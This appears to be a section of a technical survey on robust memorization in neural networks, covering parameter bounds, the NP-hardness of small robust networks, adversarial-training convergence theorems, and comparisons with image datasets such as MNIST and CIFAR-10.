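Kim and colleagues' upper bounds don't count the weights applied to the input. The table includes them as an additive term d. It assumes that N is at least d and omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Ratio ρ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Guarantee | Upper bound divided by lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N + d | √N + d | exact | 1 |
| 1/(5N√d) to 1/(5√d) | √N + d | N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) + d | wrong on a share η of each ball | at most √N |
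| 1/(5N√d) to 1/(5√d) | √N + d | N + d | exact | at most √N |
| 1/(5√d) to 1 | ρ²d² + d + √N·min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d) | N·d²·ρ⁴ + d | exact | at most Nρ² |

The upper bound in the last row combines detectors with a projection. A suitable orthogonal projection from d to m dimensions shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(m/d) but leaves the radius of the balls unchanged, so balls with different labels overlap if m is too small. Kim and colleagues take m = 9ρ²d, or a multiple of log N if that is larger, which keeps the ratio for the projected data at or below 5/6. The network then runs one detector per training point in m coordinates. Its width is of order m and its depth of order N, so it has about Nm² parameters, which is Nd²ρ⁴ up to constants. For ratios of ⅓ and above, they use all d coordinates without projecting.

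The same projection determines the width up to logarithmic factors. A width of Õ(ρ²d) is enough for every dataset, and fitting the basis-vector data takes at least ρ²d first-layer units. If d exceeds N, N replaces d in both bounds. At ratios below 1/√d, these formulas give less than one unit, and the logarithmic width of Egosi and colleagues applies instead.

For the parameter count with N larger than d, the two sides match only in the first row.

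### A million points with 1,000 coordinates

For N = 1,000,000 and d = 1,000, the formulas give the following numbers, again without constants and logarithms.

| ρ | Lower bound | Upper bound, small errors allowed | Upper bound, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3·10⁻⁹ | 2·10³ | 2·10³ | 2·10³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2·10³ | 7·10³ | 10⁶ |
| 0.0063 | 2·10³ | 4·10⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 0.1 | 1.2·10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| 0.5 | 2.5·10⁵ | 6·10¹⁰ | 6·10¹⁰ |
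| 0.9 | 8·10⁵ | 7·10¹¹ | 7·10¹¹ |

At ρ = 1/(5√d) ≈ 0.0063, the small-error bound is about 220 times the lower bound. At ρ = 0.5, the upper bound is about 250,000 times the lower bound.

Just above ρ = 6.3·10⁻⁹, the exact upper bound jumps from two thousand to a million. This jump is probably due more to the known constructions than to the problem itself, since the grouped lookup still works past this ratio without a similar jump in size and misclassifies only thin slices.

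These numbers compare growth rates and are not the sizes of actual networks. At ratios above 1/(5√d), the proof of Kim and colleagues uses the projection, which it draws at random, only if d is at least 600 log N, which is about 8,300 coordinates for a million points. So with 1,000 coordinates, their network keeps all of them at all these ratios and has at least about Nd² = 10¹² parameters, not 6·10¹⁰. At the smallest ratios, the network also keeps all 1,000 coordinates, and the layer that shifts the data relative to the grid has about a million entries by itself, most of them zero.

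### When there are at least as many coordinates as points

In the abstract of the conference version of their paper, Kim and colleagues write that their bounds are tight up to logarithmic factors over the entire range of ρ when d is comparable to N or larger. The bounds in the table don't imply this. When N = d, the upper bound Nd²ρ⁴ is ρ²d times the lower bound ρ²d². An earlier version of the abstract didn't include the claim, and Kim and colleagues list the same upper bound, Õ(Nd²ρ⁴), on their conference slides.

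Rearranging networks from the earlier sections can close this case. The argument below is deduced from those sections and may differ from the proof behind the abstract.

The detectors waste parameters because they use whole layers of mostly zero weights for each training point. The comparison network needs only one linear function of the projected input per point. A layer that already carries m coordinates can compute m of these functions at once with only a constant-factor increase in width. About log m more layers then find each class's largest value in this block of m points and compare it with the largest value from earlier blocks.

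There are N/m blocks, and each takes about log m layers with about m² entries, for a total of Nm parameters up to logarithmic factors, counting zeros. A final layer can scale and clip the difference between the two class maxima to make the output exact. With C > 2 labels, log₂ C copies of the network can each compute one bit of the label.

The three ways to process the projected points differ only in depth. For the million points at ρ = 0.5, ρ²d is 250, and the counts are as follows.

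| Arrangement | Width | Depth | Parameters | With m = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egosi and colleagues, one coordinate of one point at a time | m | Nm | Nm³ | 1.6·10¹³ |
| Kim and colleagues, one point at a time | m | N | Nm² | 6·10¹⁰ |
| Comparison network, m points at a time | m | N/m | Nm | 2.5·10⁸ |

When d is at least N, the projection has m of order ρ²N, apart from logarithms. The layers after the first then need about Nm = ρ²N² parameters, while the first layer has md = ρ²Nd. The first layer is therefore the most expensive part of the network, and the basis vectors already show that it can't be much narrower. Both bounds become

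d + ρ²Nd,

up to logarithmic factors, for every ratio between 0 and 1. The cost stays at about d until ρ reaches 1/√N and then rises to Nd.

For 1,000 small colour images with d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.5, the lower bound is about 770,000 parameters. The comparison network needs about 770,000 for the projection and 250,000 for the blocks, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Placing the detectors one after another would take about 63 million. This older arrangement matches the lower bound at every ratio only if d is at least N², because otherwise the Nm² term exceeds the first layer's parameter count at some ratios.

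When N is larger than d, the blocks also lower the upper bound for large ratios from Nd²ρ⁴ to Ndρ², so the remaining gap is at most a factor of N/d instead of Nρ². For the million points with 1,000 coordinates, the upper bound at ρ = 0.5 falls from 6·10¹⁰ to 2.5·10⁸, which is 1,000 times the lower bound. The factor is also 1,000 at ρ = 0.9.

### Counting only nonzero parameters

If only nonzero parameters are counted, the lower bound keeps only the VC term √N·min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d). Excluding zeros changes Kim and colleagues' upper bound only for ratios above 1/(5√d), where it becomes Õ(Ndρ² + d). The comparison network reaches the same rate with zeros included, so whether zeros are counted now matters only for the lower bound.

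The number of nonzero weights still depends on d. An architecture that must work for every dataset has to connect all d coordinates, since two points with different labels may differ in just one of them. Choosing a separate architecture for each dataset doesn't remove the dependence entirely. For example, if the points (1, …, 1) and (−1, …, −1) have different labels, then ε = √d. If a network reads only s of the coordinates, the projections of the two points onto those coordinates are 2√s apart, but the projected balls still have radius ρ√d. They stay apart only if s is at least ρ²d, so the first layer needs at least that many nonzero weights.

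For the million points, the lower bound at ρ = 0.5 is about 2·10³ and the upper bound is 2.5·10⁸. Very close to ρ = 1, the bounds are 3·10⁴ and 10⁹.

The gap between the bounds also reappears when d ≥ N. The lower bound is of order d, and the upper bound is of order d + ρ²Nd, so at a fixed ratio they differ by a factor of about N. In this case, a sparse first layer can replace the dense projection for the basis-vector data, but whether it can for every dataset is an open question.

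### Other distances

Kim and colleagues extend their upper bounds to other ℓp distances by enclosing each ℓp ball in an ℓ2 ball. In the worst case, this multiplies the ratio by

γ = d^|1/2 − 1/p|,

so each range in the first table ends at a ratio γ times smaller. With d = 1,000, γ is about 3.2 for p = 3 and 32 for both ℓ1 and ℓ∞. For a million points and cubes as the balls, the range in which Õ(√N + d) parameters are enough ends at 2·10⁻¹⁰ instead of 6.3·10⁻⁹.

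At ratios above 1/γ, the enclosing ℓ2 balls may overlap, and the method gives no bound. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in 1,000 dimensions, this threshold is about 0.032. Above the threshold, the best upper bound is about Nd² parameters, from the detectors of Yu and colleagues.

Processing many points per layer doesn't reduce this number. The comparison network relies on a cancellation of squares that occurs only in ℓ2. An ℓ1 or ℓ∞ detector needs about two units for each coordinate of each training point, so a layer of width proportional to d can handle only a few points.

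The lower bounds also change with the distance, as the sections on the first layer and on VC dimension explained. At ρ = 0.6, for a million points with 1,000 coordinates, the combined picture is:

| Distance | Lower bound | Upper bound | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 3·10³ | 10¹² | 4·10⁸ |
| ℓ2 | 3.6·10⁵ | 3.6·10⁸ | 10³ |
| ℓ∞ | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10⁶ |

The bounds are furthest apart for ℓ1. For ℓ∞, the jump in the required width at ρ = ½ makes the lower bound larger than for ℓ2, but the upper bound is larger still. Even when d is at least N, the lower bound for ℓ∞ is of order Nd and the upper bound is of order Nd², so the argument that closes the gap for ℓ2 doesn't work for ℓ∞.

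### Which side of the gap is loose

For N larger than d, the known networks at large ratios store about ρ²d numbers for every training point, while the lower bound grows only like √N at a fixed ratio and dimension. The VC method cannot give a lower bound above about √(Nd). For a million points with 1,000 coordinates, this limit is about 32,000, which is less than the 250,000 entries that the first layer needs at ρ = 0.5.

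Counting functions instead of shattered points gives a stronger bound when the weights have a limited number of digits. For a unit vector u, let the training points be c + u with label 2 and c − u with label 1. Then ε = 1 and the balls have radius ρ. If one function is correct for two different directions u and v, it outputs 2 on the ball around c + u and 1 on the ball around c − v. These balls therefore can't overlap, so u and −v are at least 2ρ apart.

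The set of directions that one function can handle is therefore at least 2ρ away from its mirror image. In high dimensions, two sets of equal size on a sphere can be this far apart only if both are tiny. By a standard inequality, each covers at most a fraction 2·e^(−ρ²d/2) of the sphere.

Now place N/2 such pairs far apart, each with its own direction. One function can handle all of them for at most a share (2·e^(−ρ²d/2))^(N/2) of the possible choices of directions. Covering all choices takes at least the inverse of this number of functions. To tell that many functions apart, the weights must hold about

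0.36·ρ²Nd − N/2

binary digits in total.

At ρ = 0.5, the million points with 1,000 coordinates require about 90 million digits. A network with 32-bit weights therefore needs at least 2.7 million parameters, even if its architecture can depend on the dataset. This bound is about ten times the combined lower bound and includes all constants.

The comparison network works with short weights, because rounding the projected coordinates to logarithmically many digits preserves enough of the gap between the nearest point and points with other labels. With weights of this length, the upper bound Õ(ρ²Nd) is tight up to logarithmic factors when ρ is well above 1/√d. At smaller ratios, storing N labels already takes N digits, which matches the Õ(N + d) parameters of the exact networks. For weights of ordinary precision in ℓ2, the lower bound is the loose one.

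The answer is less clear with unlimited precision. At the smallest ratios, weights with many digits reduce the number of weights from N to √N, and a similar saving might exist for larger balls. If P weights could each hold P useful digits, ρ²Nd digits would fit into about ρ√(Nd) weights. In the example, this is about 16,000 weights, so the first layer's 250,000 entries would again make up most of the total, and the current lower bound could be tight.

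The lookup doesn't obviously extend to this case, because it needs an index that is the same for every input in a ball. At a ratio such as 0.5, no grid has cells large enough to contain a ball and small enough to exclude balls with other labels. The network would need another way to narrow down the candidates for the nearest training point without first comparing the input with all N points.

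## Computing the weights: hardness results and guarantees for gradient training

That suitable weights exist leaves two questions open: whether an algorithm can compute them in a reasonable time, and whether gradient descent reaches them.

The weights of the large networks in the earlier sections are easy to compute. Explicit formulas give them for the detectors of Yu and colleagues and for the comparison network. If a network projects the data first, an algorithm can draw the projection at random and check it by measuring the projected distances. The computation becomes hard when the network has to be very small. The known guarantees for gradient training require networks far wider than the smallest ones that can fit the data within the perturbation ball.

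### A logic puzzle in two hidden units

Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide, given a dataset and a radius μ, whether a network with one hidden layer of two units can robustly memorize the data on ℓ∞ balls of that radius. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also solve thousands of other problems with no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

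The proof translates a logic puzzle called reversible 6-SAT into a dataset. The puzzle has k variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses. Every clause names six variables, some of them negated, and holds if at least one of the six entries is true. The task is to make all clauses hold at once. "Reversible" means that flipping every variable never changes whether the whole formula holds. A solution must therefore give every clause at least one true and at least one false entry. (The definition printed in the paper is weaker and applies to every formula, but the proof uses this stronger property.)

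The dataset has k coordinates, one per variable, and contains three kinds of points:

- On every axis, the points at k and −k have label 1.
- On every axis, the points at 2k and −2k have label 2.
- Each clause gives a point with label 1. Its coordinate is k/4 for a variable that appears plainly, −k/4 for a negated one, and 0 for the rest.

The radius μ is slightly below ½.

A true/false assignment defines a network with two hidden units, both of which use the sum s = v₁x(1) + … + v_kx(k), where vⱼ is 1 if variable j is true and −1 if it is false. One hidden unit computes max(0, s − 1.5k) and the other computes max(0, −s − 1.5k). The output is just under 1.5 when s is between −1.5k and 1.5k, so the nearest label is 1. Slightly outside that range, the nearest label becomes 2.

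A perturbation can change s by almost k/2. At the axis points, |s| is k for label 1 and 2k for label 2, so under perturbation it stays below 1.5k for label 1 and above 1.5k for label 2. If the assignment makes some of a clause point's six entries true and others false, |s| is at most k there and also stays below 1.5k. If all six are true or all six are false, |s| is 1.5k at the centre, and a perturbation can raise it to almost 2k.

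With k = 6, for example, the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃ or x₄ or not x₅ or not x₆" becomes the point (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5), and the threshold is 9. If all variables are true, s is 3 and can rise to almost 6, which is still below the threshold. If only x₅ and x₆ are false, s is 9, and the network labels the clause point correctly but mislabels part of the ball.

The proof also has to show that any two-unit network that works gives a solution to the puzzle. The axis points take care of most of this. Suppose the sum uses arbitrary weights wⱼ instead of ±1, and let ‖w‖₁ be the sum of their absolute values. In the ball around the label-1 point on axis j, |s| can rise to k|wⱼ| + μ‖w‖₁. In the ball around the label-2 point, it can fall to 2k|wⱼ| − μ‖w‖₁. A threshold fits between these two values only if

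|wⱼ| > 2μ · ‖w‖₁/k.

The average size of a weight is ‖w‖₁/k, and 2μ is almost 1, so no weight can be much smaller than average. All weights must therefore have nearly the same size, and only their signs are free. This leaves 2^k possible sign patterns, more than 10³⁰ for k = 100. The full proof handles the other ways of combining two units case by case.

This step depends on the perturbation balls, because the condition on the weights disappears when μ = 0. Yu and colleagues point out that the hardness of ordinary memorization doesn't imply the hardness of robust memorization, or vice versa.

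### The same data with more hidden units

Large perturbations don't cause the difficulty. Differently labelled points are at least k apart, so ε is k/2 and ρ is just under 1/k. At this ratio, the basis-vector bound requires less than one first-layer unit.

The difficulty comes from allowing only two hidden units. With 2k units, the dataset is easy to fit whether or not the puzzle has a solution. Inputs in the label-1 balls have all coordinates between −(k + ½) and k + ½, while every input in a label-2 ball has a coordinate of absolute value at least 2k − ½. Two units per coordinate, as in the detectors, can compute how far that coordinate lies outside the smaller range. The sum of these distances, divided by k − 1, is 0 on the label-1 balls and at least 1 on the label-2 balls, so adding 1 gives an output whose nearest label is always correct.

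A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses produces 800 points in 100 dimensions. The network with 200 hidden units has 601 nonzero parameters, while one with two hidden units has at most 205. The detector construction, which doesn't use the special structure of the data, has 962,797 nonzero parameters by the paper's formula.

The NP-hardness theorem and the polynomial-time construction of Yu and colleagues are compatible because they concern networks of different sizes. A robust network always exists for an architecture as large as the construction's, so there is nothing to decide. With only two hidden units, whether one exists depends on the dataset, and deciding this is NP-hard.

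Yu and colleagues say that extending the theorem to general architectures is very challenging, and that the NP-hardness results for ordinary memorization also cover only small networks. Networks near the lower bounds in the earlier sections may have many thousands of parameters, so the theorem doesn't show that computing their weights is hard.

### What adversarial training minimizes

Adversarial training repeats two steps. First, an attack algorithm searches each ball for an input on which the current network has high loss. Then a gradient step updates the weights to lower the loss on those inputs.

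The attack loss is the loss on the inputs the attack finds. The robust loss uses the worst input in each ball instead, so it is at least as large. A practical attack may miss the worst input, so a low attack loss doesn't imply a low robust loss.

Both quantities are averages over the training points. If the labels are −1 and +1 and the loss is the absolute error, an output with the wrong sign has a loss of at least 1. The network therefore classifies every ball correctly if its average robust loss is below 1/N. A robust loss of 0.01 allows mistakes in up to 1% of the balls, or 500 balls for 50,000 training points.

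Gao and colleagues proved the first of the convergence theorems considered here. Their ReLU network has H trained layers of width m, and training keeps the weights close to their random starting values. Let τ be the accuracy wanted, and let R set how far the weights may move. If

m is at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ and of order d²,

then, with high probability, the attack loss at some step is within τ of the lowest robust loss available near the start. The number of steps is of order R²H²/τ².

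The proof relies on the fact that a very wide network is almost linear in its weights near the start. For a linear function, a convex loss has no bad local minima. Let W* be the weights with the lowest robust loss in the allowed region. Gradient descent then has an average loss close to that of W* on the same sequence of attacked inputs, even if an opponent picks them. Those inputs all lie in the balls, so the loss of W* on them is at most its robust loss. Together, this gives

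average attack loss during training ≤ robust loss of W* + τ.

The argument works for any attack, even one that returns the original training points, in which case the theorem guarantees only that the network fits those points. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to the attack used in training and leave stronger attacks for future work.

The weights may change only within a very small region. For d = 3,072, the requirement of order d² alone gives a width of about 9.4 million. At that width and with R = 1, each weight matrix may change by only about one part in 13 million of its size. The first width requirement is usually much stricter. With τ = 1/N and N = 50,000, it includes a factor of N⁷, or about 8·10³², before counting R, H and the constants.

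Both this theorem and the later one for ReLU networks also restrict the attack to inputs on the unit sphere, so they cover only a thin slice of each ball. Brightening an image, for example, changes its length and takes it off the sphere.

### Whether robust weights lie near the start

The bound is only useful if the robust loss of W* is small. Gao and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer, but at an enormous width. For the quadratic ReLU, which squares the output of an ordinary ReLU, the required width is of order

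(1/τ)^(d+1) · log(1/τ),

times a constant that depends on the data and the balls. With τ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the first factor is 10³⁰⁷³.

A network with random hidden units can approximate a smooth robust classifier. The exponent arises because a standard result bounds the squared error averaged over the sphere, while robustness requires a small error at every input. Suppose the error exceeds τ at one input. Since the error can't change abruptly, it stays of order τ within a distance of order τ. This patch has d − 1 dimensions and covers about a τ^(d−1) share of the sphere, so it adds only about τ² · τ^(d−1) = τ^(d+1) to the average squared error. Ruling out such a patch requires an average squared error below τ^(d+1), so the number of random units grows as 1/τ^(d+1).

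Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, avoid the exponential dependence on d. They train the first-layer weights of a network with one hidden layer of ordinary ReLUs. All training points have length 1 and a last coordinate of ½, their labels lie between −1 and 1, and any two of them are at least δ apart. Let

γ = δ(δ − 2μ).

If γ is positive, a width polynomial in d and (N/τ)^(1/γ) is enough for adversarial training to reach an attack loss of at most τ, without an extra step to keep the weights near their initial values.

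Their robust classifier is again a sum of detectors, one per training point:

y₁·q(x₁·x) + … + y_N·q(x_N·x).

For vectors of length 1, xᵢ·x equals 1 minus half their squared distance, so it is close to 1 inside the ball around xᵢ and smaller by at least γ/2 in all other balls. The polynomial q maps the values inside the ball around xᵢ to almost 1 and those in the other balls to almost 0.

If the closest two training points have different labels, then δ = 2ε and γ = 4ε²(1 − ρ). This is the same gap that the ℓ2 detectors resolve by approximating squares. A deep network can resolve it with depth logarithmic in 1/(1 − ρ), whereas a polynomial needs a degree proportional to 1/γ. Zhang and colleagues use a polynomial of degree up to (24/γ)·ln(48N/τ).

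The large coefficients of such a polynomial increase the required width. The bound on their size grows by a factor of 64 with each additional degree, which produces a power of N/τ with an exponent proportional to 1/γ. To produce larger coefficients, the weights must move further from their initial values. If R again sets this distance, the network differs from its linear approximation by up to order R²/m^(1/6), so the width m must be at least of order R¹²/τ⁶.

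The dependence on d stays polynomial because the linear approximation fails at any single input with probability exponentially small in m^(1/3). To cover the whole sphere, the proof uses a fine grid of roughly e^(d log m) inputs. The sum of the failure probabilities over this grid is still small if m^(1/3) exceeds d log m by a constant factor, that is, if m is of order d³ up to logarithmic factors.

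The assumption that *any* two points are δ apart is stronger than robust memorization requires, since robust memorization allows points with the same label to be arbitrarily close. Here, such pairs increase the required width. If two nearly identical pictures of the same cat are 0.1 apart, then 1/γ is at least 100, even at radius zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving out the few points that are too close to others and counting them as errors, but then the network is no longer guaranteed to memorize every ball. They also note that the width for ordinary training is polynomial in 1/γ, and that their bound doesn't reduce to a polynomial one as the radius shrinks to zero.

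### How these widths compare with ρ²d

The following table compares the ρ²d first-layer units that some datasets need with the factor (N/τ)^(1/γ), for N = 50,000, d = 3,072 and τ = 1/N. It assumes a smallest distance of √1.5 ≈ 1.22, about the distance Zhang and colleagues give for random inputs in high dimensions.

| ρ | First-layer units needed in the worst case | γ | (N/τ)^(1/γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
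| 0.1 | 31 | 1.35 | 9·10⁶ |
| 0.5 | 768 | 0.75 | 3·10¹² |
| 0.9 | 2,489 | 0.15 | 5·10⁶² |

The theorem's width is a power of the last column times a power of d, but the theorem doesn't give either exponent. The proof suggests they are large, since its bound on the polynomial's coefficients is already about 10¹⁴⁷⁴ at ρ = 0.5.

As ρ approaches 1, the required first-layer width levels off at d, while the width in the training theorem grows without limit.

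The comparison is not quite fair to the training theorems, because the known networks of width Õ(ρ²d) are deep, while those of Zhang and colleagues have a single hidden layer. Their result also adds to what is known about existence, because it bounds the width that a single hidden layer needs for separated data on the sphere and perturbations that stay on it. The universal approximation argument gave no such bound.

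Still, depth can't explain most of the difference. The VC-dimension bound for shallow networks requires a width of at most about N, up to logarithmic factors, which is 50,000 here. The rest of the difference comes from a proof method that keeps the network almost linear, so these widths are not evidence that adversarial training fails in smaller networks.

### Ordinary training can end at a non-robust network

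*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves a negative result for training without an attack. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) is biased towards weights that are non-robust on the training points themselves, even when robust weights exist.

The reason is that gradient flow selects a particular kind of network from the many that fit the data. The logistic and exponential losses never reach zero, so the weights keep growing after the network fits all the labels, but their proportions converge. Earlier work showed that the limiting proportions satisfy the first-order optimality conditions for finding the smallest weights with yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 at every training point. That problem constrains the network only at the training points, not throughout the perturbation balls around them.

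The case of N perpendicular training points of length 1, half labelled +1 and half −1, can be worked out in full for a network with one hidden layer and no biases. At a solution of the optimality conditions, every hidden unit's weight vector is a linear combination of the training points that activate it. A point's coefficient is positive if its label matches the sign of the unit's output weight and negative otherwise.

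Suppose a point with label −1 activated a unit with a positive output weight. That point's coefficient would then be negative. Since the training points are perpendicular, the unit's input at the point depends only on this coefficient, so the point couldn't activate the unit, which is a contradiction. Each unit therefore responds only to the directions of training points whose label matches the sign of its output weight.

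Now start at a +1 point, where the output is exactly 1, and add t times each of the N/2 points with label −1. The positive units don't react, and each added point lowers the output by t. The output is

1 − tN/2,

which reaches zero at t = 2/N. The total perturbation has length t·√(N/2) = √(2/N).

Differently labelled points are √2 apart, so ε, which is half that distance, is about 0.707. The trained network fails whenever the ratio of the perturbation radius to ε exceeds 2/√N, which is about 0.063 for N = 1,000. At that N, the network can tolerate a radius of at most 0.045, although the separation of the data permits any radius below 0.707.

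A robust network for these data doesn't have to be large. With N hidden units, the function

y₁·max(0, x₁·x − ½) + … + y_N·max(0, x_N·x − ½)

has the correct sign everywhere within distance ½ of the training points, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.707. This network uses biases, but they aren't essential. The comparison network doesn't need any here, because all the points have the same length, and it works at every ratio below 1, though with more layers.

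Widening the trained network doesn't help, because the calculation holds for any number of hidden units. Many tiny changes add up to a large one, as with the single unit that sums all coordinates.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that on clustered data, gradient flow in networks with one hidden layer reaches weights that classify new inputs well but are non-robust. This happens even though the clusters are far apart and robust networks for the same data exist.

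Another result doesn't depend on how training proceeds. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, study networks with one hidden layer that minimize the ordinary training loss with all parameters between −1 and 1. They show that if robust memorization of the training set is much harder than plain memorization, such a network's robust accuracy on the data distribution has an upper bound, which may be low.

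### Whether adversarial training avoids this

These negative results concern ordinary training, in which the loss is computed only on unperturbed inputs. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* leaves open whether other optimization methods favour robust networks.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues gives a partial answer for the perpendicular points. The points meet its conditions after they are scaled and given a last coordinate of ½, which makes the smallest distance between them √1.5. At ρ = 0.5, γ is 0.75. If the network is wide enough and the attack always finds the worst input, adversarial training reaches weights that are correct on the part of every ball that lies on the sphere. Ordinary training of the bias-free network fails at this ratio for any width once there are more than 16 points.

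The difference may not be due only to the perturbed inputs. Zhang and colleagues also use a different type of loss, include biases, and consider a limited number of steps near the starting weights, while the negative result describes the limit as training time goes to infinity.

The positive theorems give no guarantee for narrow networks. Egosi and colleagues prove that robustly memorizing weights exist when the width is only logarithmic in N, but leave open whether standard optimization methods can find them. These narrow networks also have at least on the order of N layers, and the deep-network theorem of Gao and colleagues requires a width that grows with the 16th power of the depth. For 50,000 layers, that factor alone is about 10⁷⁵.

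## Adversarially trained networks measured against the bounds

The training theorems cover only networks far wider than any in use, so only experiments can show what adversarial training achieves at ordinary sizes. Comparing those experiments with the bounds requires N, d and the robustness ratio ρ for each dataset. Finding ρ means searching the training set for the closest pair of images with different labels.

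### The ratios of four image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, did this search in ℓ∞ for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from some ImageNet classes). They report the full distance between classes, so ρ is twice the attack radius divided by that distance. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

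| Dataset | N | d | Smallest distance between classes | Usual attack radius | ρ | Ratio for an average image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 3,072 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 257,748 | 12,288 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 0.056 | 0.020 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 54 of 255 brightness levels in at least one colour value of one pixel. An attack at the usual radius can change each value by at most about 8 levels.

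The last column uses the average distance from a training image to its nearest neighbour with a different label, instead of the distance between the closest pair. For SVHN this lowers the ratio from 0.66 to 0.23, so most of its images are much farther from any image with a different label than the closest pair are from each other.

A few images had to be removed from two of the datasets to make their separation positive. SVHN contains the same picture twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5. With both copies included, the separation is 0 and no function can memorize the data, even without perturbations. Yang and colleagues removed three SVHN examples to get the distance of 0.094. Restricted ImageNet has three such duplicate pairs.

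The ratio also depends on the number of images searched, because larger sets tend to contain closer pairs. For sets of 10,000 images, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives smallest ℓ∞ distances of 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10. These distances would make ρ about 0.23 for both datasets.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used larger perturbations in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, training MNIST networks at radius 0.3 (ρ = 0.81). They point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. Perfect robust memorization of MNIST becomes impossible at a smaller radius, about 0.37, which is half the smallest distance between differently labelled images.

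### Why these ratios don't fit the ℓ2 bounds

The CIFAR-10 ratio of 0.29 is measured in ℓ∞, so inserting it into the ℓ2 formulas would give a meaningless result. In the set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the smallest ℓ2 distance between classes is 3.61, so ε in ℓ2 is half that distance, about 1.8. The largest ℓ2 ball inside a cube of radius 0.031 also has radius 0.031, which gives a ratio of 0.017. The smallest ℓ2 ball containing the cube has radius 0.031·√3,072 ≈ 1.72, which gives a ratio of 0.95. The basis-vector bound would give 1 first-layer unit for the smaller ratio and 2,784 for the larger one.

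Because the larger ratio is still below 1, every input in one of these cubes is closer to its own training image (at most 1.72 away) than to any image of another class (at least 1.89 away). The nearest training image in ℓ2 therefore always has the right label. The comparison network, which computes one linear function per training image and takes the largest value, robustly memorizes all 10,000 images at this radius with about 31 million nonzero parameters. For this to work on all 50,000 training images, their smallest ℓ2 distance would also have to be above 3.44.

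The same argument fails for MNIST because the enclosing balls overlap. A ball that encloses a cube of radius 0.1 has radius 2.8, and the smallest ℓ2 distance is 3.03, which is less than twice that radius.

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 for MNIST, which is too large for any classifier to be right on every ball around those 10,000 images. The closest two images with different labels are 3.03 apart, so the balls around them overlap once the radius exceeds about 1.52.

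### The sizes of trained networks

The next table gives the ℓ∞ width bounds of Kim and colleagues, which jump at ρ = ½, and the size of Yu and colleagues' detector network, both computed from the measured values. It also lists the networks that researchers trained on these data: small convolutional networks for MNIST, a 40-layer wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a ResNet50 for Restricted ImageNet. Their parameter counts are calculated from the architectures.

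| Dataset and radius | First-layer units needed in the worst case | Weights in a dense layer of that width | Parameters of the trained network | Nonzero parameters of the detector network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 58 | 45,472 | about 310,000 | 565 million |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 784 | 614,656 | 3.3 million | 565 million |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 263 | 807,936 | 55.8 million | 1.84 billion |
| SVHN, 0.031 | 3,072 | 9.4 million | 55.8 million | 2.7 billion |
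| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | 38 | 466,944 | about 23.5 million | 38 billion |

All the trained networks are larger than the lower bounds and much smaller than the detector networks. Ignoring its unknown constant, the general lower bound of order √N is between 224 and 508 here, far below the size of every network in the table.

The comparison is loose partly because the lower bounds describe the worst dataset of a given size, and photographs may be much easier to fit. When Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels, the smallest distance between classes fell from 0.212 to 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.094 to 0.012 for SVHN. At radius 0.031, the random SVHN labels would make ρ about 5, so no classifier could fit them robustly. Real labels are easier to fit because images of the same class tend to lie closer together.

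Convolutional layers complicate the parameter count. The first layer of the wide residual network has 16 filters and outputs 16,384 numbers for each image, but it has only 432 weights. It has more than enough outputs to meet the width condition, and the weight count for dense layers doesn't apply to convolutions. But enough outputs don't guarantee that the layer keeps the balls apart. If all 16 filters blurred the image in the same way, the layer could merge two balls.

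The number of training images is uncertain too. For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the images during training, which yields up to 162 versions of each image, or up to 8.1 million in total, so the network has to fit more than the 50,000 images that the table assumes.

### Network size in adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues studied the effect of network size in 2017 with MNIST networks at radius 0.3. The smallest had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters and a dense layer with 64 units, and each larger network doubled these numbers. Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input by a small step that raises the loss and moves the input back into the ball whenever it leaves.

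Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size classified accurately after ordinary training. Larger networks had lower loss on the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust classification needs much more capacity than ordinary classification, because the boundary between the classes has to go around a whole cube of perturbed inputs for each image.

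The known lower bounds don't explain the collapse. Even the smallest network has about 13,500 parameters and 1,568 first-layer outputs, twice the 784 that the worst dataset requires at this ratio.

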